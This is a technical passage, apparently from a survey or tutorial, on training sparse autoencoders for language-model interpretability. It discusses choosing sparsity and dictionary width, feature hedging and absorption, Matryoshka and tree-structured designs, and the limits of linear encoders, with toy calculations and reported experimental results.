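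Chanin and Garriga-Alonso object that the method cannot choose L0 for a given width, because autoencoders of the same width but different L0 rarely have the same error. A short description also does not guarantee that the autoencoder has recovered the true features. Suppose two features are each present on 10% of inputs, with constant strength. An autoencoder can use one latent for each feature, or three latents for "only the first", "only the second" and "both". The three-latent code always has a lower L0. If the features are independent, the two-latent code needs slightly fewer bits per input, 0.94 compared with 0.95. If the features appear together on 8% of inputs, the two-latent code still needs 0.94 bits but the three-latent code needs only 0.69, so choosing the shortest description selects the wrong dictionary when features are strongly correlated.

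### Letting each input set its own number

Some methods choose the number of active latents separately for each input. *Evaluating and Designing Sparse Autoencoders by Approximating Quasi-Orthogonality* (Lee, Davies and colleagues, 2025) introduces top-AFA, which bases this number on the length of the input activation vector. If the feature directions are orthogonal, the squared length of this vector equals the sum of the squared feature strengths. Top-AFA therefore activates the strongest latents one by one until their combined length matches the vector's, and adds a loss term that penalises any mismatch.

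On two of three GPT-2 layers, top-AFA reconstructed better than TopK and BatchTopK did at any k tested. It has no k to choose, but its extra loss term has a coefficient, and values other than 1/32 gave worse results than TopK. Its theoretical support is also weak in superposition, because the error bound that Lee and colleagues prove is informative only if the largest cosine similarity between directions is less than 1/(m − 1), where m is the number of latents. With the 12,288 latents they used, that limit is about 0.00008, but any dictionary of that size in 768 dimensions must contain a pair of directions with a similarity of at least 0.035. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso add that top-AFA seems to produce a much higher L0 than most researchers consider practical.

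Other methods estimate how complex each input is. *AdaptiveK* (2025) uses a linear probe to score the text's complexity and converts the score into a k between a chosen minimum and maximum. SoftSAE (Stępień et al.) trains a small network to predict k, with a penalty that keeps the average k near a target. On Gemma-2-2b with a target of 80, SoftSAE explained 87.4% of the variance, compared with 88.2% for BatchTopK at a similar L0, and took about 6 hours to train instead of 2.5. It also still requires a sweep to choose the target.

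## Choosing the dictionary size

Nobody knows how many features a layer of a language model contains, so researchers have to choose a dictionary size without a known target. A dictionary with too few latents mixes correlated features, a problem called feature hedging. One with too many takes much more computation to train, and some of the extra latents may only split or recombine concepts that a smaller dictionary already covers.

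### Mixing in narrow dictionaries

Suppose an autoencoder has a single latent and no biases, and the data contain two orthogonal features, each with strength 1 whenever it appears. Feature 1 appears alone on 30% of inputs, feature 0 appears alone on 10%, and both appear together on another 10%. A latent that points exactly along feature 1 misses feature 0 on the 20% of inputs where it appears, so the expected squared error is 0.2.

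If the latent tilts by an angle θ towards feature 0, the expected error becomes

0.3 sin²θ + 0.1 cos²θ + 0.1(1 − sin 2θ)

The three terms are the errors on inputs with feature 1 alone, feature 0 alone and both. The total is lowest, at about 0.16, when tan 2θ = 1, a tilt of 22.5 degrees. The best latent has a cosine similarity of 0.92 with feature 1 and 0.38 with feature 0, so it matches neither. In the previous section's example, feature 0 had its own latent and the tilt was only 17 degrees.

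As in the previous section, a decoder bias reduces the problem by supplying the average amount of the missing feature. In this example, the best tilt with a bias is about 13 degrees, and it would be zero if the features were independent.

Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Feature Hedging*, trained single-latent autoencoders with biases on two such features in a 50-dimensional space. The results depended on how the second feature was related to the first:

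| Second feature | What the latent learned |
|---|---|
| Independent of the first | The first feature only |
| Fires only when the first does | The first feature plus some of the second |
| Positively correlated | The same mixture with a weak L1 penalty, but only the first feature with a strong one |
| Negatively correlated | The first feature minus some of the second |

In the second case, the latent's similarity with the second feature was about a quarter of its similarity with the first, as the calculation with a bias predicts. A stronger penalty helped only with positively correlated features, where the mixed latent also fires on inputs that contain only the second feature, which increases the penalty. In the second and fourth cases, the latent does not fire more often when it mixes features, so the penalty does not discourage mixing.

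With two latents instead of one, the autoencoders recovered both features in the two correlated cases. When one feature implies the other, adding a second latent eliminates hedging but causes absorption, another fault, which a later section covers.

### Measuring hedging in a language model

To measure hedging without knowing the true features, Chanin and colleagues trained an autoencoder on 250 million tokens, added 64 latents, and trained it on another 250 million. As a control, they also continued training the original without the new latents. If an old latent had contained part of a feature that now has its own latent, the old latent should lose that part. They therefore compared each old latent's direction in the two versions and measured how much of the difference lies in the space spanned by the new latents. The hedging degree is the average of this amount over the old latents, minus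 the result for 64 random directions to allow for chance.

Chanin and colleagues tested widths from 128 to 65,536 latents on Gemma-2-2b. The hedging degree was much higher at 4,096 latents and below, but was still above zero at 65,536. Changing L0 from about 5 to 200 had much less effect than changing the width. BatchTopK autoencoders hedged more than those with an L1 penalty, which fits the toy result for positively correlated features.

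The decline with width may look larger than it is. Adding 64 latents expands a dictionary of 128 by half, but a dictionary of 65,536 by only 0.1%. The score averages over all the old latents, and most latents in a large dictionary are only weakly related to any of the 64 new ones. A low score for a large dictionary therefore does not show that few of its latents are mixtures.

Chanin and colleagues found an example of hedging when they added a single latent to a dictionary of 8,192. The new latent learned to fire on links to CSS stylesheets in web pages. The old latent that lost the most of the new latent's direction responded to "rel", an HTML attribute that such links use. It had apparently contained some of the narrower stylesheet feature until that feature had its own latent.

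### What extra latents gain and cost

Widening a dictionary reliably improves reconstruction. In 2024, Gao and colleagues fitted a formula to the errors of TopK autoencoders trained on GPT-4. For m latents with k active, the share of variance left unexplained is about

exp(−0.50 + 0.26 ln k − 0.017 ln m − 0.042 ln k ln m) + exp(−1.32 − 0.085 ln k)

With k at 32, the first term falls from 0.16 at 1 million latents to 0.10 at 16 million. The second term is 0.20 at any width, so the formula predicts that no dictionary can explain more than 80% of the variance with 32 active latents. Gao and colleagues suggest that the activations may contain unstructured noise or structure that sparse autoencoders cannot capture.

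You can't tell from the formula when a dictionary is large enough, because the error falls smoothly, with no bend at the true number of features. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, show that the error would decline smoothly even with ideal learning. If every new latent learned exactly one new feature, from the most common to the rarest, and firing rates followed a power law, the error would also fall as a power law.

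Lower error at a larger width is also weak evidence of a better dictionary, because, as Gao and colleagues point out, a wider choice of latents makes low error easier to achieve. An infinitely wide dictionary could have a direction for every possible activation vector. It would reconstruct perfectly with one active latent, but we would learn nothing from it about the model's features. Their other measures give better support for large dictionaries. For example, across 61 classification tasks, the best single latent generally predicted the labels better as width increased.

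The computation needed for training rises faster than the dictionary width, m. Gao and colleagues found that the number of training tokens needed for convergence grew roughly as m^0.6 for GPT-2 small and m^0.65 for GPT-4. At the GPT-4 rate, a dictionary ten times as wide needs about 4.5 times as many tokens. Each token also takes about ten times as much computation, so the total is about 45 times higher. Since the number of tokens grows more slowly than the width, the average latent fires on fewer than half as many tokens if k stays the same. The rarest latents have the least data to learn from, and some never fire at all.

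Some of the new latents come from feature splitting, in which several narrow latents replace a broader one. Bricken and colleagues found that a latent for base64, a way of encoding data as text, became three latents in a larger dictionary: one for letters, one for digits and one for encoded ASCII text.

A larger dictionary can also combine features. Suppose the data contain objects in three colours and three shapes. A dictionary with six latents can have one for each colour and each shape, and it needs two active latents to describe a blue square. A dictionary with nine latents can have one for each combination, so it needs only one active latent. A sparsity penalty favours the nine combinations, although the six simpler latents describe the data's structure better.

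### The case against a single correct width

Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) argue in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* that even a large dictionary will not find canonical units. Such units would form a unique and complete set of features that cannot be broken down further, and some researchers had hoped that a large enough dictionary would find them. The team compared eight autoencoders with 768 to 98,304 latents on one layer of GPT-2 small, and two on Gemma 2 2B.

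Their first method, stitching, moves latents from a larger dictionary into a smaller one. A latent counts as new if its cosine similarity with every latent in the smaller dictionary is below a threshold (0.7 for GPT-2). Adding new latents usually improved the smaller autoencoder's reconstruction. Adding the others usually made it worse, because the autoencoder then represented the same information twice. Those latents could instead replace their counterparts in the smaller dictionary.

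A dictionary of 1,536 latents had 657 that were new relative to a dictionary of 768, and adding them to the smaller dictionary reduced its error by almost 10%. One of the new latents responded to the phrase "make sure", and the closest latents in the smaller dictionary had similarities to it of only about 0.3. The smaller dictionary was therefore missing some features altogether.

The second method tests whether latents can be broken down. Leask and colleagues trained a second autoencoder, with 2,304 latents, on the 49,152 decoder directions of a GPT-2 autoencoder. This meta-autoencoder used about four latents to describe each direction. It described a latent for Albert Einstein in terms of scientists, famous people, Germany, astronomy, electricity and words beginning with E. Given only such descriptions, GPT-4o-mini picked the right latent out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% by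 chance. The meta-autoencoder's directions also resembled those of an ordinary autoencoder with 3,072 latents, which suggests that some latents in large dictionaries are combinations of latents from smaller ones.

A weakness of this test is that related true features may have related directions. If GPT-2 had a separate feature for Einstein, its direction might well be similar to the one for scientists, and a meta-autoencoder would break it down in the same way. The meta-autoencoder also left about 45% of the variance in the directions unexplained, so these combinations miss much of what the latents contain.

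### The case for convergence

Peng and colleagues reach a more optimistic conclusion. They assume that activations really are sparse sums of true features, which they call atoms, and prove that even a dictionary with too few latents can recover the most common ones. Let pᵢ be the share of inputs on which feature i fires, and let T(m) be the sum of these rates over all features except the m most common. A dictionary of m latents recovers every feature for which

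pᵢ ≥ C × T(m)

where C is a constant that does not depend on m. As the dictionary grows, T(m) shrinks and the guarantee covers more features. Peng and colleagues call this the recovery principle. It requires the right L0, a reconstruction error close to the best possible, strengths that vary continuously, and no feature that always appears with another. A separate theorem covers features that imply one another.

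The guarantee is weak in practice. If firing rates are proportional to rank to the power of −1.5, a dictionary 1,000 times as wide is guaranteed to recover only ten times as many features. On SynthSAEBench, the benchmark by Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, the guarantee covers no features at the recommended 4,096 latents, because the remaining features have a combined rate of about 9 per input, the most common feature has a rate of 0.4, and C is greater than 1. In simulations, Peng and colleagues recovered many more features than the theorem guarantees, so the evidence for the principle is mainly experimental.

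They tested it on two embedding models, gemini-embedding-2 and llama-embed-nemotron-8b, which turn a whole text into one vector. On about 90 million texts, they trained TopK autoencoders at nine widths from 512 to 131,072, and raised k from 32 to 128 as the width grew. A direction counted as persistent if it had a one-to-one match, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7, in every larger dictionary. For the Gemini model, they also repeated training from different starting weights at three widths:

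| Width | Persistent, Gemini | Persistent, Nemotron | Found again at the same width, Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 59.2% | 50.6% | 91.8% |
| 4,096 | 72.6% | 69.4% | 87.0% |
| 32,768 | 48.5% | 38.9% | 54.5% |

The last column helps explain the others. At 512 latents, a second run found almost all the same directions, but wider dictionaries kept only 59% of them, as one would expect if many of the latents were mixtures that wider dictionaries separate. At 32,768 latents, wider dictionaries kept nearly as many directions as a second run of the same width found, so most of the disagreement may come from variation between training runs rather than from the change in width.

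Two other results support the principle. At the larger widths, common latents were more likely to persist than rare ones. Dictionaries trained on different collections of text shared 26–59% of their directions. Directions found by principal component analysis, a standard statistical method, mostly had no match, and the share that matched never exceeded 15%.

Peng and colleagues also found that splitting can reverse. At 512 latents, the Gemini dictionary had a latent for words beginning with "a", which fired on 96% of those beginning with "ab". At 2,048 latents, the best latent for "a" fired on only 24% of them, because a separate latent fired on "ab" words instead. At 131,072 latents, the figure was back to 95%. Peng and colleagues explain this with a family of three features, such as "pet", "dog" and "cat". With one latent for the family, the autoencoder learns a mixture that fires for every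 pet. With two, the best choice is "pet plus dog" and "pet plus cat", so no latent fires for all pets. With three, each feature can have its own latent. However, the dip disappeared when the smaller dictionaries also had a k of 128, so a low L0 may have caused most of the splitting.

### How far the two results conflict

The two papers partly measure different things. Leask and colleagues measure how many latents in a large dictionary are missing from a small one, while Peng and colleagues measure how many latents in a small dictionary persist in larger ones. Both numbers can be high at once. For example, the 2,974 persistent directions in the Gemini dictionary of 4,096 would account for only about 2% of the latents in the dictionary of 131,072. Most latents in the largest dictionary were not tested for persistence because there was no larger dictionary to compare them with.

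The main disagreement is about whether wide dictionaries separate features or combine them. Peng and colleagues prove that, under their conditions, no exact dictionary can use fewer active latents per input than the true one. The nine latents for coloured shapes use one where the true features use two, but this doesn't contradict the theorem, which assumes that every combination of features occurs. An object that is entirely red cannot also be blue. The theorem also assumes that strengths vary. One direction can represent every blue square if "blue" and "square" have constant strengths, but if the two strengths vary independently, blue squares fill a wedge that no single direction can cover. Whether combining features reduces the number of active latents therefore depends on how the strengths of real features vary.

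L0 may explain much of the difference. It stayed between 35 and 44 in all of Leask and colleagues' GPT-2 dictionaries, although the widest was 128 times as wide as the narrowest. Training at a low L0 favors latents that combine features, so these dictionaries may have contained combinations because they were too sparse, not too wide. Applying a meta-autoencoder to wide dictionaries with a higher L0 would test this. The models also differ, since Leask and colleagues studied activations inside a language model and Peng and colleagues have not yet tested their predictions on such activations.

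Persistence is also a lenient test. A similarity of 0.7 allows an angle of 45 degrees, so the hedged latent tilted by 22.5 degrees would still match a correct one. Features that always appear together would merge at every width, and the merged latent would also count as persistent. The results are good evidence that dictionaries of different sizes share many directions, but they do not show that these directions are exactly the true ones.

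### Features that could absorb extra latents

Both sides of the dispute describe features as single directions, but some features may be curved or have several dimensions. Researchers call these feature manifolds. One example is the circle of weekdays mentioned earlier, which Joshua Engels and others found in a group of GPT-2 latents, as Leask and colleagues note. Such a feature could take up many latents without giving the researcher any new information.

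Suppose every point on a circle of radius 1 is equally likely. Four latents pointing right, up, left and down can reconstruct every point, but a point halfway between two adjacent latents needs a total activation of 1.41. With 8 evenly spaced latents, the highest total is 1.08, and with 24 it is 1.01. Adding latents therefore keeps lowering the L1 penalty, though by less each time. Michaud and colleagues saw trained autoencoders cover a circle with dozens of latents in this way.

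In one model of training, each latent goes where it lowers the total loss most, so a common manifold competes for latents with rare features that have none yet. Suppose firing rates fall with a feature's rank i as i^−(1+α), and the loss on a manifold with n latents falls as n^−β. If β is greater than α, the number of features found grows in proportion to the dictionary size. If β is smaller, manifolds take a growing share of the latents as the dictionary grows. In one simulation where the most common feature was a manifold and all the others were single directions, a dictionary of 100 million latents found only 3 million features.

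It is uncertain whether this happens in language models. For hollow spheres in six to eight dimensions, Michaud and colleagues measured a β of about 0.05, and the loss kept falling up to at least 10,000 latents per sphere. But when the points also varied in strength (their distance from the centre), the loss stopped improving at about two latents per dimension. A likely reason is that a strong point far from a latent's direction can activate it as much as a weak point near that direction, so a threshold can no longer restrict the latent to a small part of the surface. Real features also vary in strength, which is the best argument that manifolds will not absorb latents without limit.

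The evidence on α is less clear. In two Gemma autoencoders, latents' firing rates fell as a power of their rank, with exponents of 0.57 and 0.74. Michaud and colleagues infer that α is about 0.5 to 0.7, well above 0.05. But in their formula the exponent is 1 + α, which would make α negative, and manifolds would not take over. The firing rates of latents may also differ from those of true features.

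Looking for latents with nearly identical directions is a more direct check, since a crowded manifold should produce many of them. Some Gemma autoencoders had between 10 and 100 latents with a similarity above 0.97 to their nearest neighbour. Michaud and colleagues examined one of these autoencoders and found that every such neighbour was dead, so these latents were not dividing up a manifold. An image model had many more near-identical latents, but they may have been simple duplicates.

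### A procedure for choosing a width

No single measurement gives the right width, and the best width may differ between concepts. When Leask and colleagues used the best single latent to predict labels in eight datasets, the effect of width varied from one dataset to another. A researcher can still narrow the choice by comparing several dictionaries:

1. Decide what the dictionary is for. If possible, collect labelled examples of some relevant concepts, including rare ones, because small dictionaries tend to miss those first.
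2. Train at least three widths on the same layer and data, such as 4,096, 16,384 and 65,536. Choose L0 separately for each, since a wider dictionary can cover more of the features active on an input. By Gao and colleagues' estimate, each fourfold increase in width needs about 2.5 times as many training tokens.
3. Train a second autoencoder at each width from different starting weights.
4. Look for each latent of interest in the second run and in the wider dictionaries. If the second run contains it but the wider ones do not, it may be a mixture that extra latents have separated, or a broad latent that has split. Read the texts on which its replacements fire to find out which, and try a higher L0 if it has split. If even the second run lacks it, improve the training before adding latents.
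5. Check for groups of live latents with nearly identical directions. If most of the extra latents join such groups, a wider dictionary is unlikely to help.
6. Choose the smallest width beyond which the latents of interest stay the same and the results on the labelled examples stop improving. If neither happens within the budget, use the widest dictionary that trains reliably, and place more trust in latents that also appear in the second run.

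Researchers with only enough computing power to train one width can partly check for hedging by adding 64 latents to the finished autoencoder and training it further alongside a copy without them. If an old latent then contains less of a new latent's direction than its counterpart in the copy does, it was probably hedging.

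## Handling features that imply one another

Widening a dictionary reduces hedging, but it creates another problem when one feature implies another. For example, every input that contains the feature "dog" also contains the feature "animal". An autoencoder with a latent for each can lower its sparsity penalty by switching off the "animal" latent on dogs, which researchers call feature absorption.

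### Why absorption lowers the loss

Suppose the features "animal" and "dog" have directions at right angles, and each has strength 1 whenever it appears. Animals appear in 25% of inputs and dogs in 5%. The absorbed dictionary below replaces the "dog" direction with the sum of both directions, scaled to length 1.

| | True dictionary | Absorbed dictionary |
|---|---|---|
| Active on other animals | "animal" at 1 | "animal" at 1 |
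| Active on dogs | "animal" at 1, "dog" at 1 | "dog" at 1.41 |
| Average L0 | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| Average total activation | 0.30 | 0.27 |

Both dictionaries reconstruct every input perfectly, so their losses differ only in the penalty. For each dog input, absorption lowers the penalty by λ under L0 and by 0.59λ under L1.

The encoder produces this pattern by subtracting the dog direction from the "animal" latent's encoder vector. When the input is a dog, the animal and dog contributions cancel, so the latent stays at zero. Its decoder direction is exactly right; only its firing pattern is wrong. The "dog" latent fires on the right inputs, but its decoder direction has a cosine similarity of only 0.71 with the true dog direction.

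*A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith et al., 2024) proves that an L1 penalty falls with every increase in absorption, even when absorption is only partial. If δ is the share of the parent feature ("animal") that the child's latent ("dog") takes over, and decoder directions have length 1, the two latents' total activation on a dog is 1 − δ + √(1 + δ²). This total falls from 2 to about 1.41 as δ rises from 0 to 1. An L0 penalty falls only once the "animal" latent switches off completely.

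They also trained an L1 autoencoder with four latents on four orthogonal features. The autoencoder recovered all four features when they fired independently. When one feature fired only when another did, at the rates in the example above, the autoencoder learned the absorbed dictionary for that pair and still recovered the other two features.

Absorption is often partial. A single latent cannot represent two strengths that vary separately, so when the researchers varied the parent feature's strength, the parent's latent fired weakly on inputs containing the child, as a correction. With both features at strength 1, the child's latent had an activation of 1.27 and the parent's only 0.22. When the parent feature's strength fell to 0.75, the parent's latent did not fire. Partial absorption also occurred when the child appeared without its parent 5% of the time.

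Absorption still helps TopK and BatchTopK autoencoders, which have no sparsity penalty to reduce, because it frees a latent to reconstruct something else. A BatchTopK autoencoder with a k of 2 showed clear absorption on 12 features. However, the stated firing rates imply a true L0 of about 2.1, so the low k may have contributed.

*How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) explains absorption more generally. Absorption turns a hierarchy into mutually exclusive categories, such as "dog" and "animal other than a dog". These categories are stable under the training objective when the original features are not.

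A strong penalty can also remove the specific features. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, use "absorption" for this different outcome, in which one parent latent replaces its children's latents. In their model, k children are active at once, and each child's direction is the parent direction plus a part of its own with length α. Using only the parent latent costs λ and leaves a squared error of α²k, while using all k child latents costs λk and leaves no error. The parent alone is therefore cheaper when

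λ > α²k / (k − 1)

With two active children and an α of 0.5, the threshold is 0.5. If only one child can be active at a time, the parent alone never gives a lower loss. Trained TopK autoencoders switched near the predicted point in 12 of 16 settings.

### Measuring absorption with first letters

Chanin and colleagues looked for absorption in language models using the first letter of a token, because it is a general feature with many known special cases. For example, the token "short" implies "starts with S". They prompted the models with a few examples, such as "tartan has the first letter: T", and then asked for the first letter of a new token. They mainly studied Gemma Scope, a public collection of JumpReLU autoencoders for Gemma 2 models, at widths of about 16,000 and 65,000.

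One latent in layer 3 seemed to detect words starting with S, with an F1 of 0.81, but it did not fire on "short". A latent for variants of "short" fired instead. Its direction had a cosine similarity of 0.12 with a linear classifier's direction for "starts with S", about a fifth of the first latent's similarity. But the "short" latent fired about five times as strongly, so it contributed a similar amount of the S direction.

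Setting the "short" latent to zero greatly reduced the model's preference for the correct letter. After the researchers removed the S direction from this latent, setting it to zero no longer had a significant effect. The model was therefore using the absorbed S direction to spell the word.

Chanin and colleagues turned this case into a measurement:

1. Train a linear classifier, or probe, for each letter on the language model's activations.
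2. Find the main latents for the letter. Start with the single latent that predicts it best and add another if this raises the F1 by more than 0.03, so that a clean split into "capital L" and "lowercase l" does not count as absorption.
3. Collect the tokens that the probe classifies correctly but on which all the main latents are silent.
4. Estimate how much setting each active latent to zero would lower the correct letter's score relative to the average of the other letters.
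5. Count a case of absorption if the latent with the largest effect leads the next by at least 1.0 and has a cosine similarity above 0.025 with the probe.
6. Divide the number of cases by the number of tokens with that letter that the probe classifies correctly.

Absorption occurred in every language-model autoencoder tested, including L1 and TopK ones. The rate was higher in wider dictionaries and at lower L0, and varied greatly between letters. A wider dictionary has more latents for individual words, each of which can take over part of a general feature. Changing either setting to reduce absorption has a drawback, because a narrower dictionary has more hedging and a higher L0 makes the first-letter latents fire on more wrong tokens.

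The measure probably underestimates absorption. It excludes cases where the main latent fires weakly or where several latents share the absorbed feature. It also fails after layer 17 of Gemma 2 2B, because by then the model has copied the letter to the position where it writes the answer, so changing the original token's latents has little effect. The rates were measured only on spelling, so they may not apply to other hierarchies, such as "dog" and "animal".

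### Matryoshka autoencoders

Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, change the training loss so that general latents have to work without the specific ones. They put the latents in a fixed order and choose several nested groups, each containing the first m latents. In their main experiment, the groups had 2,048, 6,144, 14,336, 30,720 and 65,536 latents. Each group has to reconstruct the input on its own, and the loss adds up the errors:

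‖x − x̂₂₀₄₈‖² + ‖x − x̂₆₁₄₄‖² + … + ‖x − x̂₆₅₅₃₆‖²

Here x̂₂₀₄₈ is the reconstruction from the first 2,048 latents. The loss also includes the usual term to prevent dead latents. The encoder runs only once, and BatchTopK selects the active latents from the whole dictionary.

In the dog example, suppose the smallest group contains only the "animal" latent. If that latent fires on a dog, the group's squared error is 1, because the dog part is missing. If it doesn't fire, the error is 2. Absorption therefore adds 1 to the error. With an L1 penalty on both groups, it also saves 1.59λ per dog, so it lowers the loss only if λ is above about 0.63. Without the inner group, it lowers the loss at any positive λ. This protection requires the parent to enter in an earlier group than the child. If both first enter in the same group, the parent never has to reconstruct the input without the child.

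In a test on a tree of 20 known features, an ordinary L1 autoencoder's parent latents switched off when their children fired. A Matryoshka autoencoder kept its parent latents on and recovered the feature directions with only small errors. Its group sizes were redrawn at every training step in this test, but fixed sizes worked slightly better on Gemma 2 2B.

The language-model comparison used layer 12, 65,536 latents and an L0 of 40:

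| | BatchTopK | Matryoshka |
|---|---|---|
| Absorption rate | 0.49 | 0.05 |
| Latents needed per first letter | 3 | 1 |
| Explained variance | 72% | 70% |

Training took about 50% longer with five groups. At higher L0, the two autoencoders' reconstructions harmed the model's predictions about equally when substituted for its activations. The Matryoshka directions also had less in common with one another. A meta-autoencoder like the one Leask and colleagues used explained 42% of the variance in these directions, compared with 55% for BatchTopK.

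Bussmann and colleagues also report large gains for Matryoshka autoencoders on two tests that remove latents and measure the effect on classifiers, but Chanin found both tests unreliable, with scores that can fall as training continues. On models trained on board games, Matryoshka autoencoders were no better than other designs, and slightly worse at an L0 above 150. The best support from tests with known features comes from SynthSAEBench, where two thirds of the features belong to hierarchies. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that Matryoshka autoencoders recovered features best on this benchmark.

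Using several groups matters more than the exact number. Three groups gave better reconstruction but more absorption than five. Ten groups reduced absorption slightly more than five, but made the latents less interpretable and harmed the model's predictions more.

### Balancing absorption against hedging

The smallest groups are narrow dictionaries, so they are prone to hedging. In the dog example, if only the inner group's error counted and there were no bias, the best "animal" latent would tilt about 13 degrees towards "dog". In their study of hedging, Chanin and colleagues point out that it adds some of the child's direction to the parent's encoder, while absorption subtracts some. They therefore give each group's error a weight β, so that the two effects can cancel.

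They tested this on a parent that fired on 25% of inputs, with three children that each fired on 15% of the inputs where the parent fired. The inner group contained one latent. With a β of 0 for this group, the autoencoder showed absorption, and with a very large β it showed hedging. A β of 0.25 gave nearly perfect latents. The experiment tested whether the loss would preserve the true dictionary, not whether training could find it, because training started from that dictionary.

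When the children's rates were 2%, 20% and 50%, no single weight worked for all of them. The best compromise, 0.17, left slight absorption of the rarest child and slight hedging with the most common one. A separate weight for each latent might work better, but the team left this for future work.

On Gemma-2-2b, they trained autoencoders with five groups of 128 to 32,768 latents and multiplied the weight by a constant factor at each step inward. A factor of about 0.75 makes the weights about 0.32, 0.42, 0.56, 0.75 and 1, from the innermost group outward. This gave better results on sparse probing and feature splitting than equal weights or an ordinary autoencoder, and kept absorption low.

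Bussmann and colleagues recommended equal weights after finding that weighting each group in proportion to its number of new latents increased absorption. With their standard five groups, that rule would give the smallest group only a seventeenth of the largest group's weight, a much steeper reduction. The two results are therefore compatible, and 0.75 is a reasonable starting factor.

### Penalising similar directions

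Absorption makes the child's decoder direction resemble the parent's, so another approach is to penalise similar directions. *Superposition Without Interference?* (2026) adds a penalty of this kind to a TopK autoencoder. For directions of length 1, it is equivalent to

γ × (sum of (vᵢ · vⱼ)² over all pairs i < j)

where γ sets its strength. In the dog example, the penalty is zero for the true dictionary and 0.5γ for the absorbed one. Full absorption saves only 0.029λ on an average input, so a γ above about 0.06λ makes it more expensive than the true dictionary.

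Some absorption remains. For small δ, the saving grows in proportion to δ but the penalty grows only with δ², so a little absorption always lowers the loss. If γ is 0.1λ, the loss is lowest when δ is about 0.2. The "animal" latent then fires on dogs at about 80% of its proper strength, which is much better than not firing at all.

The penalty would also push apart latents whose true features have related directions, as "dog" and "animal" may in a language model. OrtSAE applies a uniform penalty to decoder weights, and *C²R* (2026) warns that such a penalty can also destroy rare features early in training. *C²R* instead regularises the latents' activations, and reports further improvements from combining this method with OrtSAE.

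*Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (2025) penalises overlap between one latent's encoder vector and another's decoder direction. The penalty greatly reduced the number of dead latents, but it should do little to prevent absorption. In the dog example, this overlap is zero in the true dictionary, and also in the absorbed one because its "animal" encoder subtracts the dog direction. A penalty meant to prevent absorption should compare decoder directions with each other.

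### Building the tree into the dictionary

A Matryoshka autoencoder orders its latents but does not record which latents are parents of which others. *Tree SAE* (Cao, Nhat and colleagues, 2026) assigns each latent either a parent in an earlier layer of the dictionary or no parent. A child's activation is set to zero when its parent is inactive. If "dog" is a child of "animal", the "animal" latent must fire on dogs, although it could still fire too weakly. As in a Matryoshka autoencoder, the loss adds up the errors of successively larger parts of the dictionary.

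During training, the method moves any child that has been inactive for more than 10 million tokens to a parent with a high accumulated loss, where extra latents are likely to be useful. Many latents still die, which Cao and colleagues attribute to the rigid structure.

On GPT-2 small, with about 24,000 latents, Tree SAE had about as little absorption as Matryoshka and reconstructed activations better than Matryoshka or TopK. The true features of a language model are unknown, so these scores can't be used to check whether the learned trees match a true hierarchy.

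Success on known features does not always carry over to language models. *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) proposes an autoencoder that picks latents one at a time, subtracting each one's contribution before choosing the next. Cao and colleagues report that it captured a synthetic hierarchy that BatchTopK and Matryoshka autoencoders could not fully reconstruct, but that it had more absorption than TopK on GPT-2 small. A likely reason is that picking the best match first favours merged directions. For a dog input, the merged direction has a dot product of 1.41 with the input, compared with 1 for either true direction.

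### Finding absorption in a finished dictionary

With labelled examples of a general concept, a researcher can check any layer without measuring effects on the model's answers. The first three steps are the same as in the first-letter test: train a probe, find the main latents, and collect the examples that the probe gets right but the main latents miss. For each latent j that fires on those examples, calculate its share of the concept's direction:

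share = fⱼ(vⱼ · p) / (x · p)

Here p is the probe's direction, x is the activation vector, and fⱼ and vⱼ are the latent's activation and decoder direction. The "dog" latent's share of "animal" is 1 in the absorbed dictionary above and 0 in the true dictionary. Chanin and colleagues suggest using this share in place of their slower ablation step, adding up the shares of several latents, and including examples where the main latents fire weakly. A child whose true direction resembles its parent's will also have a positive share, so a high share is evidence of absorption only if the main latents don't fire or are unusually weak. Where the layer allows it, removing the probe direction from the suspected latent and repeating the ablation gives stronger evidence.

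Without labels, a narrower dictionary can serve as a reference. Bussmann and colleagues trained dictionaries of several sizes on a small model that had been trained on children's stories. In the 300-latent dictionary, one latent fired on female words, including the names "Lily" and "Sue". In the 1,000-latent dictionary, "Lily" had its own latent, and the counterpart of the female-words latent no longer fired on that name.

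Pairs of latents with similar decoder directions that almost never fire together are also worth checking. Some will be a parent and the child that absorbed it. Others will be siblings, such as "dog" and "cat", that both contain part of "animal". The researcher has to read the texts on which the latents fire to tell these cases apart. Searching for latents that always fire together would miss full absorption, because the parent does not fire when the child does. That search also produces false matches. For example, Cao and colleagues found that a latent for words about time, such as "morning", fired weakly whenever a latent for "Republican" and "Democrat" did.

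If a dictionary shows absorption, a researcher can still detect the general concept by combining the main latent with the latents that absorbed parts of it. This combination still misses cases where the researcher hasn't found the absorbing latent, so a probe trained directly on the activations is safer when missing the concept would be a serious problem.

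## Choosing between a linear and an iterative encoder

Even with a perfect dictionary, firing patterns can be wrong, because the encoder still has to work out which few directions produced each input. A standard autoencoder does this in one linear step, then applies a threshold or keeps only the largest values. Sparse coding, as in Olshausen and Field's work on images, instead searches for a good combination of directions separately for each input.

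### How one linear step picks the wrong latent

Suppose a dictionary has latents for "dog", "wolf" and "snow", with directions (1, 0, 0), (0.8, 0.6, 0) and (0, 0, 1). An input with a dog at strength 2 and snow at strength 1 is (2, 0, 1). If the encoder vectors equal the decoder directions, the readings are 2 for "dog", 1.6 for "wolf" and 1 for "snow". A TopK autoencoder with a k of 2 keeps "dog" and "wolf" and drops "snow". A shared threshold doesn't help, because any threshold low enough to keep "snow" also keeps "wolf".

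A sequential search also picks "dog" first, but then subtracts the dog's contribution, which leaves (0, 0, 1). The new readings are 0, 0 and 1, so it picks "snow" and reconstructs the input exactly. The "wolf" reading came entirely from the dog, so it disappears once the search subtracts the dog's contribution. This effect is called explaining away.

Training a linear encoder could also fix this case. If the "wolf" encoder vector changes to (0, 1.67, 0), the "wolf" latent no longer responds to dogs but still activates at full strength for wolves. But this kind of fix can work for every latent only if there are no more features than dimensions.

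### The amortisation gap

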